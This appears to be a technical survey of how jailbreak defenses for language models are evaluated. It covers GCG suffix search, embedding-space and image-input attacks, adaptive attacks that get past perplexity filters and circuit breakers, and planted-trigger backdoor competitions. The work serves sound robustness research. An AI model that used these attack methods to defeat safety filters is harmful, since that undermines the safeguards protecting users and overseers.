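Suppose a tester uses GCG to search for 20-token suffixes to a fixed list of requests. A missed input is a 20-token suffix that works on one of those requests but that the search didn't find. An untested input is an adversarial input of another kind, such as a rewording of the request, a conversation over several turns, or an image sent with the text. Gradient masking produces missed inputs. A perfect optimizer would find every suffix that works, but it would still leave the other kinds of input untested.

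Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give an example of an untested input that got past a certified defense. The defense, by Kumar and colleagues, has a second model check every substring of a prompt and refuses to answer if any of them looks harmful. Adding a suffix to a harmful request can't hide it, because the original request is still one of the substrings. The guarantee is therefore as good as the second model's ability to recognize that request. The proof is valid but assumes that the attacker leaves the request unchanged. Schwinn and colleagues replaced the harmful words in one request with vague ones, which the second model accepted, and then used GCG to find a suffix that made the chatbot begin the harmful answer anyway.

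By early 2025, researchers had found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get it past most leading models of the time. Schwinn and colleagues cite this as a weakness that people found and automated attacks had missed.

Image researchers faced the same issue, since a classifier that withstands small pixel changes may fail when the colors or the weather change. But they usually stated a limit on the size of the pixel changes, and understood that robustness within it was necessary but not sufficient for real security. Papers on chatbots rarely set such a limit. Rando and colleagues explain that a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so any text can count as an attack. A chatbot's worst-case robustness therefore usually means robustness to any text it can read, and a test with 20-token suffixes covers very little of that.

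### Text is hard to search even without a defense

Someone defending the usual evaluations could object that the comparison with images is unfair. Attacks on undefended image classifiers almost always succeed, so when one fails against a defended classifier, the defense must have caused the failure, and testers could look for the cause and undo it. GCG often fails even against undefended language models, so its failure against a defended one doesn't indicate a fault in the defense, and no repair will give text a smooth gradient.

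The objection is right that GCG's failure against a defended chatbot doesn't by itself show that the defense masks gradients. But the objection doesn't strengthen the claim that the defense is robust. If a search often fails on models with no protection, its failure on a protected model is less informative than the same result would be for images.

Tokens are discrete, but an embedding-space attack, which directly changes the vectors that a model reads, has smooth gradients. Schwinn and colleagues used one to make Llama-2-7B-Chat begin a compliant reply to every harmful request in their test, needing an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. But an ordinary user can't type those vectors, so the result doesn't show that any text would have the same effect.

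Testers can use a different search instead of repairing the gradient. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself: reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes, and manual attacks by people. They argue that image classifiers were the exception in computer security, because an algorithm that needed little compute could break an image defense better than any person. In the rest of the field, they say, the best attacks come mostly from human ingenuity, with software as an aid.

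### Can a costly search protect?

Jain and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2023. Attackers on image models are usually limited to changes too small to see. That limit makes little sense for text, because nobody needs to hide a strange suffix from a chatbot. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured in model evaluations. By their estimate, GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, and producing one suffix can take hours on several graphics processors (GPUs). Their own experiments allowed 513,000 evaluations, spread over two models. On this view, a defense that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is useful even if adversarial inputs still exist. Their example was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as improbable and which GCG had trouble evading.

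They also thought it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows everything about a defense. They noted that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret model parameters.

Athalye and colleagues had already rejected limits on an attacker's computing for image attacks. They wrote that if finding an adversarial input takes one second for one defense and ten seconds for another, the second is no more robust. That example doesn't rule out security from much longer searches, such as one that would take a thousand years. Nasr and colleagues accept that the amount of computing an attack needs can provide security, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computing than current technology can supply. But they don't accept that a defense is secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours.

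Guessing a 19-bit key takes at most about 524,000 tries, close to the 513,000 evaluations in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. Modern encryption keys are much longer, with at least 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the maximum number of tries.

The compute an attack requires is also hard to measure. GCG needs hours of GPU time, but a better search might need far less. The compute used by the best known attack is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum required, just as robustness after an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case robustness. Cryptographers have the same difficulty in principle, but their estimates have survived decades of attempts to find shortcuts, while GCG dates from 2023. Jain and colleagues wrote that the weakness of text optimizers might change rapidly or might not, and asked whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of compute for an attack. An attacker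 also may not need the full amount for each target, since Zou and colleagues found that some suffixes optimized on open models also worked on closed ones.

The heavy computation that token search requires also hinders the defender. Adversarial training protected image classifiers because a few gradient steps were enough to produce a strong attack for every training batch. Jain and colleagues found it infeasible to run GCG during training, so they trained on handwritten attack prompts instead. GCG still succeeded 95% or 96% of the time on the two models trained with those prompts, compared with 96% on the ordinary model.

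For a company that wants to discourage casual misuse, it can still be sensible to measure how much computation an attack takes. The company's claim then has to be about that amount, for example that a certain attack needed 500,000 evaluations per success. A developer who reports the same result as robustness is claiming more than the test showed.

### Could harmful inputs simply be rare?

GCG may fail because only a tiny fraction of token sequences would make a well-trained model misbehave, but that fraction could still contain a huge number of sequences. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. If only one in a trillion worked, there would be about 10⁷⁸ working suffixes, yet a tester who tried 256,000 at random would have about one chance in four million of finding any.

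Rarity among random strings is also a poor measure of how hard an input is to find. Grammatical English sentences are extremely rare among random token sequences, but people write them easily, and most handwritten jailbreaks consist of them.

Carlini and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of rarity. They built cases in which about one in a million contexts made GPT-2, an older language model, produce a particular token. The better of their two optimizers solved only 11% of these cases, although brute force had shown that solutions existed. However, the tokens were harmless, and the study doesn't show how common harmful sequences are in any chatbot.

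If harmful inputs are rare among the prompts people normally type, few users will come across one by accident. Rando and colleagues think newer models may well have improved in this average sense, but that their worst-case robustness has barely changed. For an attacker searching for harmful inputs, rarity only affects how much work the search takes, so the case for relying on rarity is the same as the case for relying on the effort an attack requires.

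### The five warning signs in text

Each of the signs that made image researchers suspect gradient masking has a rough equivalent for language models.

| Sign in image tests | Equivalent in text | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | A short run of GCG beats a long one | GCG's loss can rise between steps, so the tester has to keep the best suffix |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Handwritten or model-written prompts beat GCG | Common without any defense |
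| An unlimited attack falls short of 100% | An attacker free to write any text falls short of 100% | Common without any defense |
| Random sampling finds inputs that the gradient attack misses | Random token swaps succeed where GCG fails, for the same number of forward passes | GCG may be little better than random search anyway |
| A larger allowed change doesn't raise success | A longer suffix doesn't raise success | A longer suffix is also harder to search |

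The check with an unlimited attacker carries over to text least well. An attacker can usually write anything to a chatbot from the start, yet Schwinn and colleagues note that attacks on language models succeeded only with considerable manual effort. They suggest instead training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a certain hidden input. An attack that can't extract the key has then failed on a problem known to have a solution.

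Jain and colleagues explain why lengthening the suffix can weaken an attack on a language model. Raising the limit on pixel changes gives an image attacker more options without adding compute per step. But adding tokens to a suffix multiplies the number of possible suffixes, so a search with a fixed number of steps covers a smaller share of them. In one of their tests, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and 20-token suffixes 32%. A tester who lengthens the suffix should therefore raise the number of steps as well.

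For image classifiers, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, used the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks to distinguish a real gain in robustness from a mere increase in the difficulty of the attack, and read intermediate results as a mixture of the two. Handwritten prompts often beat GCG on undefended chatbots, so the comparison has to include the undefended model. Some invented success rates show how this works:

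| | GCG | Black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 60% | 90% |
| Defense A | 5% | 85% |
| Defense B | 5% | 10% |

A developer who ran only GCG would rate defenses A and B equally. The black-box attack is almost as effective against A as against no defense, so A does little except stop GCG. Both attacks are much weaker against B, as they would be if B were really robust, but they could also be weaker because B made both searches harder.

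Even a result like A's doesn't prove that the defense has masked the gradient. GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, while handwritten prompts are fluent. A filter that blocks gibberish could stop nearly every suffix of GCG's kind from working and have no effect on fluent prompts. The black-box attack would then have succeeded with inputs of a kind GCG doesn't search, rather than with inputs GCG missed. To look for missed inputs, the tester can optimize suffixes on the undefended model and try them on the defended one. If they work where a direct run of GCG found nothing, the direct run missed suffixes of the kind it was searching for. The same method exposed weaknesses in defensive distillation and stochastic activation pruning, two defenses for image classifiers.

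Outside researchers often can't make these comparisons, because companies don't release undefended versions of their closed models. After Zou and colleagues published their suffixes in 2023, some companies updated their models, and the suffixes stopped working. Schwinn and colleagues observe that nobody outside those companies can tell whether the models became more robust or the companies merely made the weakness harder to find.

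## Tests for adversarial inputs that token search misses

To measure how often a search misses adversarial inputs, a tester can run it on problems with known solutions. Robustness can't explain a failure on these problems, so the failure must come from the search. Researchers developed such a test for image classifiers in 2022 and tried the idea on a language model a year later.

### Planting a solution in an image classifier

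Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced the binarization test, which alters a defended classifier so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial input. The tester keeps every layer of the network except the last, which turns internal features into a label, and then does the following for each image.

1. Make random copies of the image, some changed by clearly less than the allowed limit and others changed by exactly the limit.
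2. Run all the copies through the retained layers and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the original and the slightly changed copies one label, and the copies at the limit another. If no such layer separates the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this two-label classifier.

Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial input, because it is within the allowed changes and gets a different label from the original. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds one of these copies or another input that changes the label. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

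A high score means little if adversarial inputs are so common that guessing finds them. The test therefore includes a random attack that tries about as many changes as the real attack makes queries, and the real attack should do far better. The tester can also make the test harder by moving the boundary between the labels closer to the planted inputs. For one defense, this lowered the test scores of two weaker attacks, which had left the defense with 32.32% and 8.16% accuracy. An attack that had cut accuracy to 0.71% kept a perfect score. Even a good attack will fail if the test is too hard, so Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack finds nearly every planted input, then checking that random guessing still does much worse.

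Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. One of the other two had a claimed accuracy of 60.15% under attack, but the original attack found the planted adversarial input for only 4% of the images. The cause was a bug: some layers kept adjusting to the incoming images, so the network changed during the attack. After they froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted input, and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less. The remaining defense used a detector, which the original attack had ignored. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector lowered the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

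The 4% score was enough to discredit the evaluation before anyone had broken the defense. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding a mistake in a proof, which is a good reason to reject the proof even though the theorem may still be true.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its two-label classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. The improved attacks on four defenses broke them but still failed the test. These attacks were strong enough to refute the robustness claims but probably still missed some adversarial inputs.

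### Rare tokens in GPT-2

For text, Carlini and colleagues found solutions by brute force instead of planting them. They took fixed pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama", but a few sequences lead to something else, such as a closing bracket. For each test case, they chose a token that GPT-2 produced for about one sequence in a million. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced this token, even one that brute force had not found.

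They built eight sets of cases, in which the attack controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and had to produce targets of different lengths. They then made the task easier by giving the attacks more tokens than the known solution needed. The pass rates, averaged over the sets, were:

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
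| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

If one context in a million works, a million random guesses would solve about 63% of the cases. A standard GCG run uses 256,000 forward passes. Using them all for random guessing would solve about 23% of the cases, so an optimizer with the same number of passes would have to solve more than that to be worth running.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attack should at least pass these tests before anyone considers it reliable. GCG appeared the following month and became the standard attack, but nobody seems to have published a score on this test for GCG, any later optimizer, or any newer model. The 11.1% is therefore a result for ARCA on GPT-2, not an estimate of how often GCG finds existing solutions in a current chatbot.

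### Planted triggers in larger models

Two competitions come closest to repeating this test. In both, the organizers trained secret trigger texts into a model and asked contestants to find inputs with the same effect.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, analyze a 2023 competition that used Pythia, an open model. The organizers had trained it to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Contestants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. Their attacks could use up to two days of computing on an A100, a powerful GPU. The success score measured how closely the model's output matched the target text, from 0 to 1, so it isn't a share of cases solved. On a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were:

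| Method | Success score |
| --- | --- |
| GBDA | 0.056 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 |

A tester who ran only the published GCG code would have concluded that most of the targets could not be reached, although every one had at least ten solutions. Most contestants got close to a perfect score, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could do so. One team found that a search converged much faster if it started from a known trigger for another target, even an unrelated one, so the team reused every trigger it found as a starting point. Reusing triggers may work only on models with planted triggers, but it shows that a reported GCG failure can come from searches of very different strength.

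Contestants mostly found triggers other than the planted ones. The winning team's triggers scored 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, compared with about 0.14 for randomly chosen sentences. The model evidently responded to many inputs that the organizers hadn't planted. Finding any of these counts as a success in a robustness test, but a tester looking for a hidden backdoor would have failed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that this gap grows with model size.

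For the other competition, described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string, the trigger, followed the request. Contestants had to find, for each copy, a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model gave lower scores to more harmful answers. The five copies' average scores added up to 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

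The best of the twelve entries scored −33.4 and the next best −29.7. Three entries scored between 9 and 13, so they found almost nothing, even though the organizers set no limit on the search and a solution existed for every model. Two entries beat the planted trigger on one of the five models, and none did on the other four. The winning team's suffix for that one model shared no tokens with the planted trigger.

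The two leading teams also had help that an ordinary tester wouldn't have. All five models came from the same base model, so comparing them revealed the tokens in each trigger, which had unusual embeddings. For four of the models, this let the winners narrow their search from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The third-place team, which used a genetic algorithm with GCG as one of its steps, scored −20.4, about two thirds of the way from the score with no trigger to the score with the planted triggers.

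### How much a failure should change a tester's mind

Let r be the probability, before the test, that a request has no adversarial input of the kind searched for, and let p be the probability that the search finds one if it exists. After the search fails, the probability that none exists is

r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − p))

Most published defenses have turned out to be weak, so suppose the tester starts with r at 10%. The table takes its values of p from the pass rates in the GPT-2 test and adds a hypothetical strong attack.

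| Attack that failed | p | Probability that no adversarial input exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 10.3% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| ARCA with ten times the tokens | 30.6% | 13.8% |
| A strong attack | 95% | 69.0% |

If ARCA fails, the tester's confidence that no solution exists rises from 10% to about 11%, which hardly makes the test worth running. If an attack that finds 95% of existing solutions fails, that confidence rises to 69%, which still leaves considerable doubt because the tester started at only 10%.

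For GCG, p is uncertain. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%. Used as values of p, these would raise the tester's probability from 10% to 13% or 48%. The true p could be higher than the success rate, because some of the requests may have had no solution.

A defense can also lower p. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) simplifies the forbidden behavior to producing the word "purple", which makes success unambiguous. As the models received more training against this behavior, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handmade starting point. Finding one suffix took an average of 12 hours on an A100. Without these changes, GCG would have had a lower chance of success, and a tester could have mistaken the difference for robustness. A tester therefore has to measure p on the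 defended model, which is why Zimmermann and colleagues leave most of the defended network in place when they build their test.

Repeating a weak attack does not reliably make up for its weakness, because every run of the same optimizer has the same loss, method of choosing candidates and bugs. The bug in the defense that scored 4%, for example, would have undermined every restart. If the failures were independent, twenty failures of an attack with p at 11.1% would raise the tester's probability from 10% to 54%. But if the attack always solves the same 11.1% of cases and never solves the rest, twenty failures provide no more evidence than one.

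Failures on different requests can also share a cause, in which case repeating the test may add little evidence. If a filter blocks every gibberish suffix, GCG fails on 100 requests for the same reason, and the tester learns only about the filter. A failure by a different method, such as a person writing prompts by hand, adds more evidence because it is less likely to have the same cause.

### From test cases to harmful requests

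An attack's success rate on test cases with known solutions can be higher or lower than its success rate on harmful requests. On GPT-2, ARCA solved 11.1% of the rare-token cases, but when Carlini and colleagues used it to elicit toxic phrases and let it add 30 tokens after a question, it succeeded 84% of the time. On LLaMA, an early chat model without safety training, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the question and 2% when they came before it.

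Brute force can only supply test cases whose solutions are common enough for it to find. If only one suffix in a trillion makes a chatbot answer a harmful request, no test case built this way will have solutions that rare, and an optimizer that solves every one-in-a-million case may still miss the suffix. GPT-2 also had no training to avoid a closing bracket, whereas safety training deliberately makes harmful answers less likely.

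The rare-token test also ends once the target tokens appear, whereas a harmful request needs a whole answer. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran GCG on three open models from 2024 and 2025 and judged the replies both by their opening words and by their meaning, using GPT-4o for the latter. Success rates were much higher when judged by the opening words. An attack can therefore be good at forcing tokens and considerably worse at getting harmful answers.

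On the other hand, harmful requests give token search an easier target in one respect, because a chatbot can answer them in many ways and any of those answers counts, whereas the rare-token test accepts only one exact output. The tests with known solutions therefore show that token search can miss inputs that exist, sometimes nearly all of them, but a tester can't assume the same miss rate for a particular chatbot.

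### Attacks through images

Some chatbots accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a further layer converts these into the same form as token embeddings, so the language model can process them alongside the text. Every step has a usable gradient, so an attacker can run projected gradient descent on the pixels, just as they would against an image classifier.

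Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems, Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, through their image inputs. They started from random noise, allowed changes of almost any size, and adjusted the pixels for up to 500 steps to make a toxic phrase the most likely start of the reply. The attack succeeded in every case and usually required only a small change to the noise.

Mini GPT-4 is a useful comparison because it contains Vicuna with its parameters unchanged. On Vicuna alone, the best text attack produced toxic phrases in at most 8% of cases. Vicuna was still capable of producing such phrases after its training, because some inputs to Mini GPT-4 elicited them every time. The attacker had to deliver those inputs through a channel that gradient descent could search.

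Users can send images to these systems, so this result is a complete break. A text-only evaluation does not test such images.

### Attacks on embeddings

An embedding-space attack removes the image and changes the vectors directly. The one that Schwinn and colleagues ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2023 adds some vectors e to the request and updates all their entries together:

e ← e − α · sign(∇L(e))

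Here α is the step size and L is much the same loss as GCG's, which measures how improbable an affirmative opening is. The vectors can move any distance. The attack took an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes per request, compared with 256,000 forward passes for one GCG run. Each step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the gradient's size doesn't matter. Without taking the sign, the attack needed about ten times as many steps.

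The attack's 100% success rate counts replies that began with the required opening, and some of these later broke down into repetition. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) checked the replies for refusals and counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. This measure is rough because it can also count nonsense. On Llama-2, 68.5% of attacks succeeded by this measure when judged on the first reply with the right opening. The figure rose to 100% when the attack continued to produce replies and only one of them had to succeed. Across the four models tested, attacks that changed just one vector eventually succeeded on at least 99.4% of the requests.

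Counting any success among many attempts is reasonable when an attacker can try repeatedly, but the result needs to be compared with repeated attempts that use no attack. The same study tried to extract facts about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget them. The model answered 3.6% of the questions correctly when asked plainly, 30.9% under the best embedding-space attack, and 27.8% when asked each question 100 times with random sampling and no attack.

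### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defense that acts on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They trained the model on harmful answers so that its activations would point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The loss for this is

max(0, cos(a, a′))

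where a and a′ are the activations of the original and the new model on the same harmful text, and the cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A second loss keeps the activations on ordinary conversations close to what they were. Because the training targets harmful answers and not particular prompts, Zou and colleagues argued, it should work against attacks that nobody has foreseen.

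They tested the defense more thoroughly than most, using an embedding-space attack as well as GCG. On a Mistral model, the defense cut GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% and the embedding-space attack's from 92.1% to 15.7%. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% and the embedding-space attack's from 80.4% to 9.6%.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the success rates for the embedding-space attack suspicious. An attack on continuous inputs with no limit on the changes should succeed every time, and a rate below 100% is one of the warning signs from image research. They conceded that this rule might not apply to chatbots, then changed the attack in three ways. First, they used signed steps because the original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size. Second, they started from a readable instruction. The original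 attack started from a row of meaningless tokens, and the model gave the required opening and then repeated those tokens. Third, they generated a reply after every fifth step, for a total of 20, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

| Embedding-space attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
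| Signed steps and a readable start | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The last row counts an attack as successful if any of 20 tries succeeds, so repetition alone could explain some of the increase, but not most of it. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the defended models gave harmful answers to 4.9% and 1.2% of requests with no attack. If those rates applied to each of 20 independent replies, no more than about 63% and 21% of requests would get a harmful reply. The judge doesn't seem to have inflated the result either. When Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand, they found one reply that it had wrongly counted as harmful and three that it had wrongly counted as harmless.

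This result is closer than any other on language models to the history of image defenses. The inputs were continuous and the gradients existed, yet the search missed nearly all the adversarial inputs until Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and the starting point. The defense did make the search harder, since the original attack had worked well on the undefended models, but it is less clear whether the defense masked the gradient. Signed steps would fix the problem if the gradient had only become too small, but Schwinn and Geisler changed the starting point at the same time and didn't report the two effects separately.

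The new attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so although it disproves the claim of robustness to embedding-space attacks, it can't show whether circuit breakers make a model any safer against text. Testing that requires text attacks, and Schwinn and Geisler mention that other evaluators were already getting past the defense with handwritten prompts.

### Why a harmful vector may have no harmful text

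Suppose again that an embedding is a single number, with tokens at 0, 1 and 4, and that a model gives a harmful answer only when the number is between 2 and 3. An embedding-space attack will easily succeed by moving the embedding to 2.5, but no token lies in that range, so no text can make the model give a harmful answer.

Real embeddings leave far more room for this. In Llama-2-7B, each one has 4,096 entries, so an attack on 20 positions can adjust 81,920 numbers freely. An attacker who writes 20 tokens must choose from about 32,000 fixed points at each position. A tester could try all 32,000 one-token suffixes in an afternoon, and probably none would unlock many harmful requests, but a single free vector unlocked nearly all such requests.

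On Llama-2, embedding-space attacks eventually succeeded on every request, while Schwinn and colleagues cite an original success rate of 56% for GCG. The remaining 44% may include some requests with a working suffix that GCG missed and others with no working suffix, but the embedding result doesn't show which are which.

The inference is much stronger in the other direction, because every text of 20 tokens is also a sequence of 20 vectors. If no vectors in those positions could produce a harmful answer, no text there could either. Withstanding a well-tuned embedding-space attack would therefore be good evidence that a model is robust to text of that length. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack as a sanity check, but consider it unrealistically strong as a representation of what users of a closed system can do. The threat is direct for open models, because anyone with the parameters can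 input any vectors.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might get harmful output from a model with safety training. Their evidence was indirect. In tests that used only harmless tokens, their text optimizers missed solutions that existed, and the attacks that did produce toxic output used images instead of text. GCG succeeded against Vicuna the next month, which Schwinn and colleagues took as confirmation of the conjecture.

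It does confirm the conjecture, which claimed only that such an attack might exist for some such model. But other models that GCG fails to break may have no adversarial input for a better search to find. In the tests on models from 2024 and 2025, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models, and attributes this to loss surfaces that are harder to search. If that is right, the larger models look more robust than they are. But the three models came from different developers and were trained differently, and GCG would also succeed less often on the largest one if it had fewer adversarial inputs.

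## What changes when only the attack is improved

When GCG fails on a request, a better attack on the same model with the same allowed inputs can show whether GCG missed a working suffix.

Chen and colleagues (2025) report such a comparison in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They ran several optimizers on three undefended open models, using 50 harmful requests and 20-token suffixes. One was I-GCG, from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. It decides at each step how many tokens to replace, starts with easy requests, and reuses their suffixes on harder ones. Another was I²-GCG, which Chen and colleagues built on I-GCG.

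| Attack success rate, no defense | GCG | I-GCG | I²-GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66% | 100% | 100% |

GCG failed on 24 of the 50 requests on Llama-2 and on 17 on Llama-3. All of those requests had a working suffix, so robustness can't explain the failures. The table also gives a direct estimate of p, the chance that GCG finds an adversarial input if one exists, which is 52% on Llama-2 and 66% on Llama-3. A tester who starts out 10% confident that a request has no working suffix should therefore be 19% confident after a failure on Llama-2 and 25% confident after one on Llama-3.

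The study's crude judge counted a reply as a success if it contained none of ten refusal phrases, so some of the successes may be harmless or incoherent. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### One kind of filter, two evaluations

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes the average

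(1/n) · [−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, so their scores are high. But a long, fluent request can hide a short suffix by lowering the average. Suppose a request of 20 tokens averages 3, a suffix of 20 tokens averages 9, and the threshold is 7. The whole prompt averages 6 and passes. A windowed filter scores each short stretch of text separately, and it would block this prompt because of the stretches that score 9.

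Jain and colleagues tested both versions in 2023, with windows of 10 tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value found in a standard set of harmful requests, so that neither filter blocked any of those requests without a suffix. Both filters stopped every ordinary GCG suffix on Vicuna, but they also blocked about 6% and 9% of harmless instructions, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that simply discards what it flags.

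Their adaptive attack added perplexity to GCG's loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

With α at 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Raising α further made the attack ineffective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped, but only 32% of the attacks then passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% can have both passed it and succeeded. Jain and colleagues concluded that, given the optimizers of the time, the filter worked even against an attacker who knew about it.

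Part of the difficulty may have come from this loss. An attacker only needs a perplexity below the threshold, but the formula keeps rewarding lower perplexity after the suffix has passed, even when that makes the jailbreak less likely to work. A better loss would drop the perplexity term once the suffix was under the threshold. Still, fluency seems to be hard for token-level optimizers in general. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* reports that forcing suffixes to be coherent during the search often prevents the attack from succeeding.

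Chen and colleagues then reported that I²-GCG succeeded 99.3% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a perplexity filter. The better search may not explain the whole difference between this figure and the one from 2023, because the models differ, the number of requests was 50 instead of 100, and Chen and colleagues used a different filter, by Alon and Kamfonas.

That filter also seems to have been more lenient. In the same study, ordinary GCG suffixes, built without regard to the filter, still succeeded 28% of the time on Vicuna with the filter on, while the filters of Jain and colleagues had let none through on Vicuna. The 99.3% therefore doesn't show that I²-GCG would get past the windowed filter, the one that had hindered GCG.

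Other attacks don't need to solve this problem. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, tested a perplexity filter on three models. The filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9%. It had no effect on AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm, or JSAA, which uses simulated annealing (a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate). On Qwen-2.5-7B, AutoDAN succeeded 61% of the time and JSAA 94%, with or without the filter.

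### Taking I²-GCG apart

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about search by changing one part of their own attack while keeping the model, filter, requests and judge the same. At each step, I²-GCG makes 512 copies of the current suffix, replaces one token in each with a token sampled from the vocabulary, and scores every copy. It uses no gradient. Chen and colleagues ran every changed version for 100 steps, or 51,200 candidates per request, and repeated each test with three random seeds.

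| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the filter | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference version, 100 steps | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Search ignores the filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| Tokens can differ between search and test | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Gradient selects the candidate tokens | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Every request starts from the same suffix | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
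| Full version, up to 500 steps | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The two largest drops come from mistakes in the evaluation. When the search leaves out the filter, it optimizes a suffix for Llama-3 alone, which the tester then tries on Llama-3 plus the filter. Nothing in the search favors text that the filter will accept. The reference version treats the filter and the model as one system and scores each candidate by that system's final loss. More steps on the unfiltered model probably wouldn't help much, because the search still wouldn't account for the filter.

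Chen and colleagues found the same effect with three defenses that add text to the prompt. ICD adds examples of refusals, Self-reminder adds a safety instruction, and PAT adds a defensive text tuned in advance. The table gives each defense's robustness first against suffixes that I²-GCG built on the undefended model, then against suffixes it built with the defense in place.

| Defense | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
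| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| ICD | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| PAT | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |

A developer who tested only with suffixes from the undefended model would have reported robustness of 70% to 100%. None of these four defenses uses randomness, and I²-GCG did much worse against defenses that do.

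The other evaluation mistake is to optimize one token sequence and then give the model a different one. An optimizer works with token numbers, but a chatbot usually receives text and splits it into tokens again. If the search produces the tokens "to" and "day", the resulting text may be encoded as the single token "today". Even an extra space between the request and the suffix can change the split. Chen and colleagues wrote separate code for each model to make the two sequences identical, and the attack's success rate rose from 9.3% to 88.0%.

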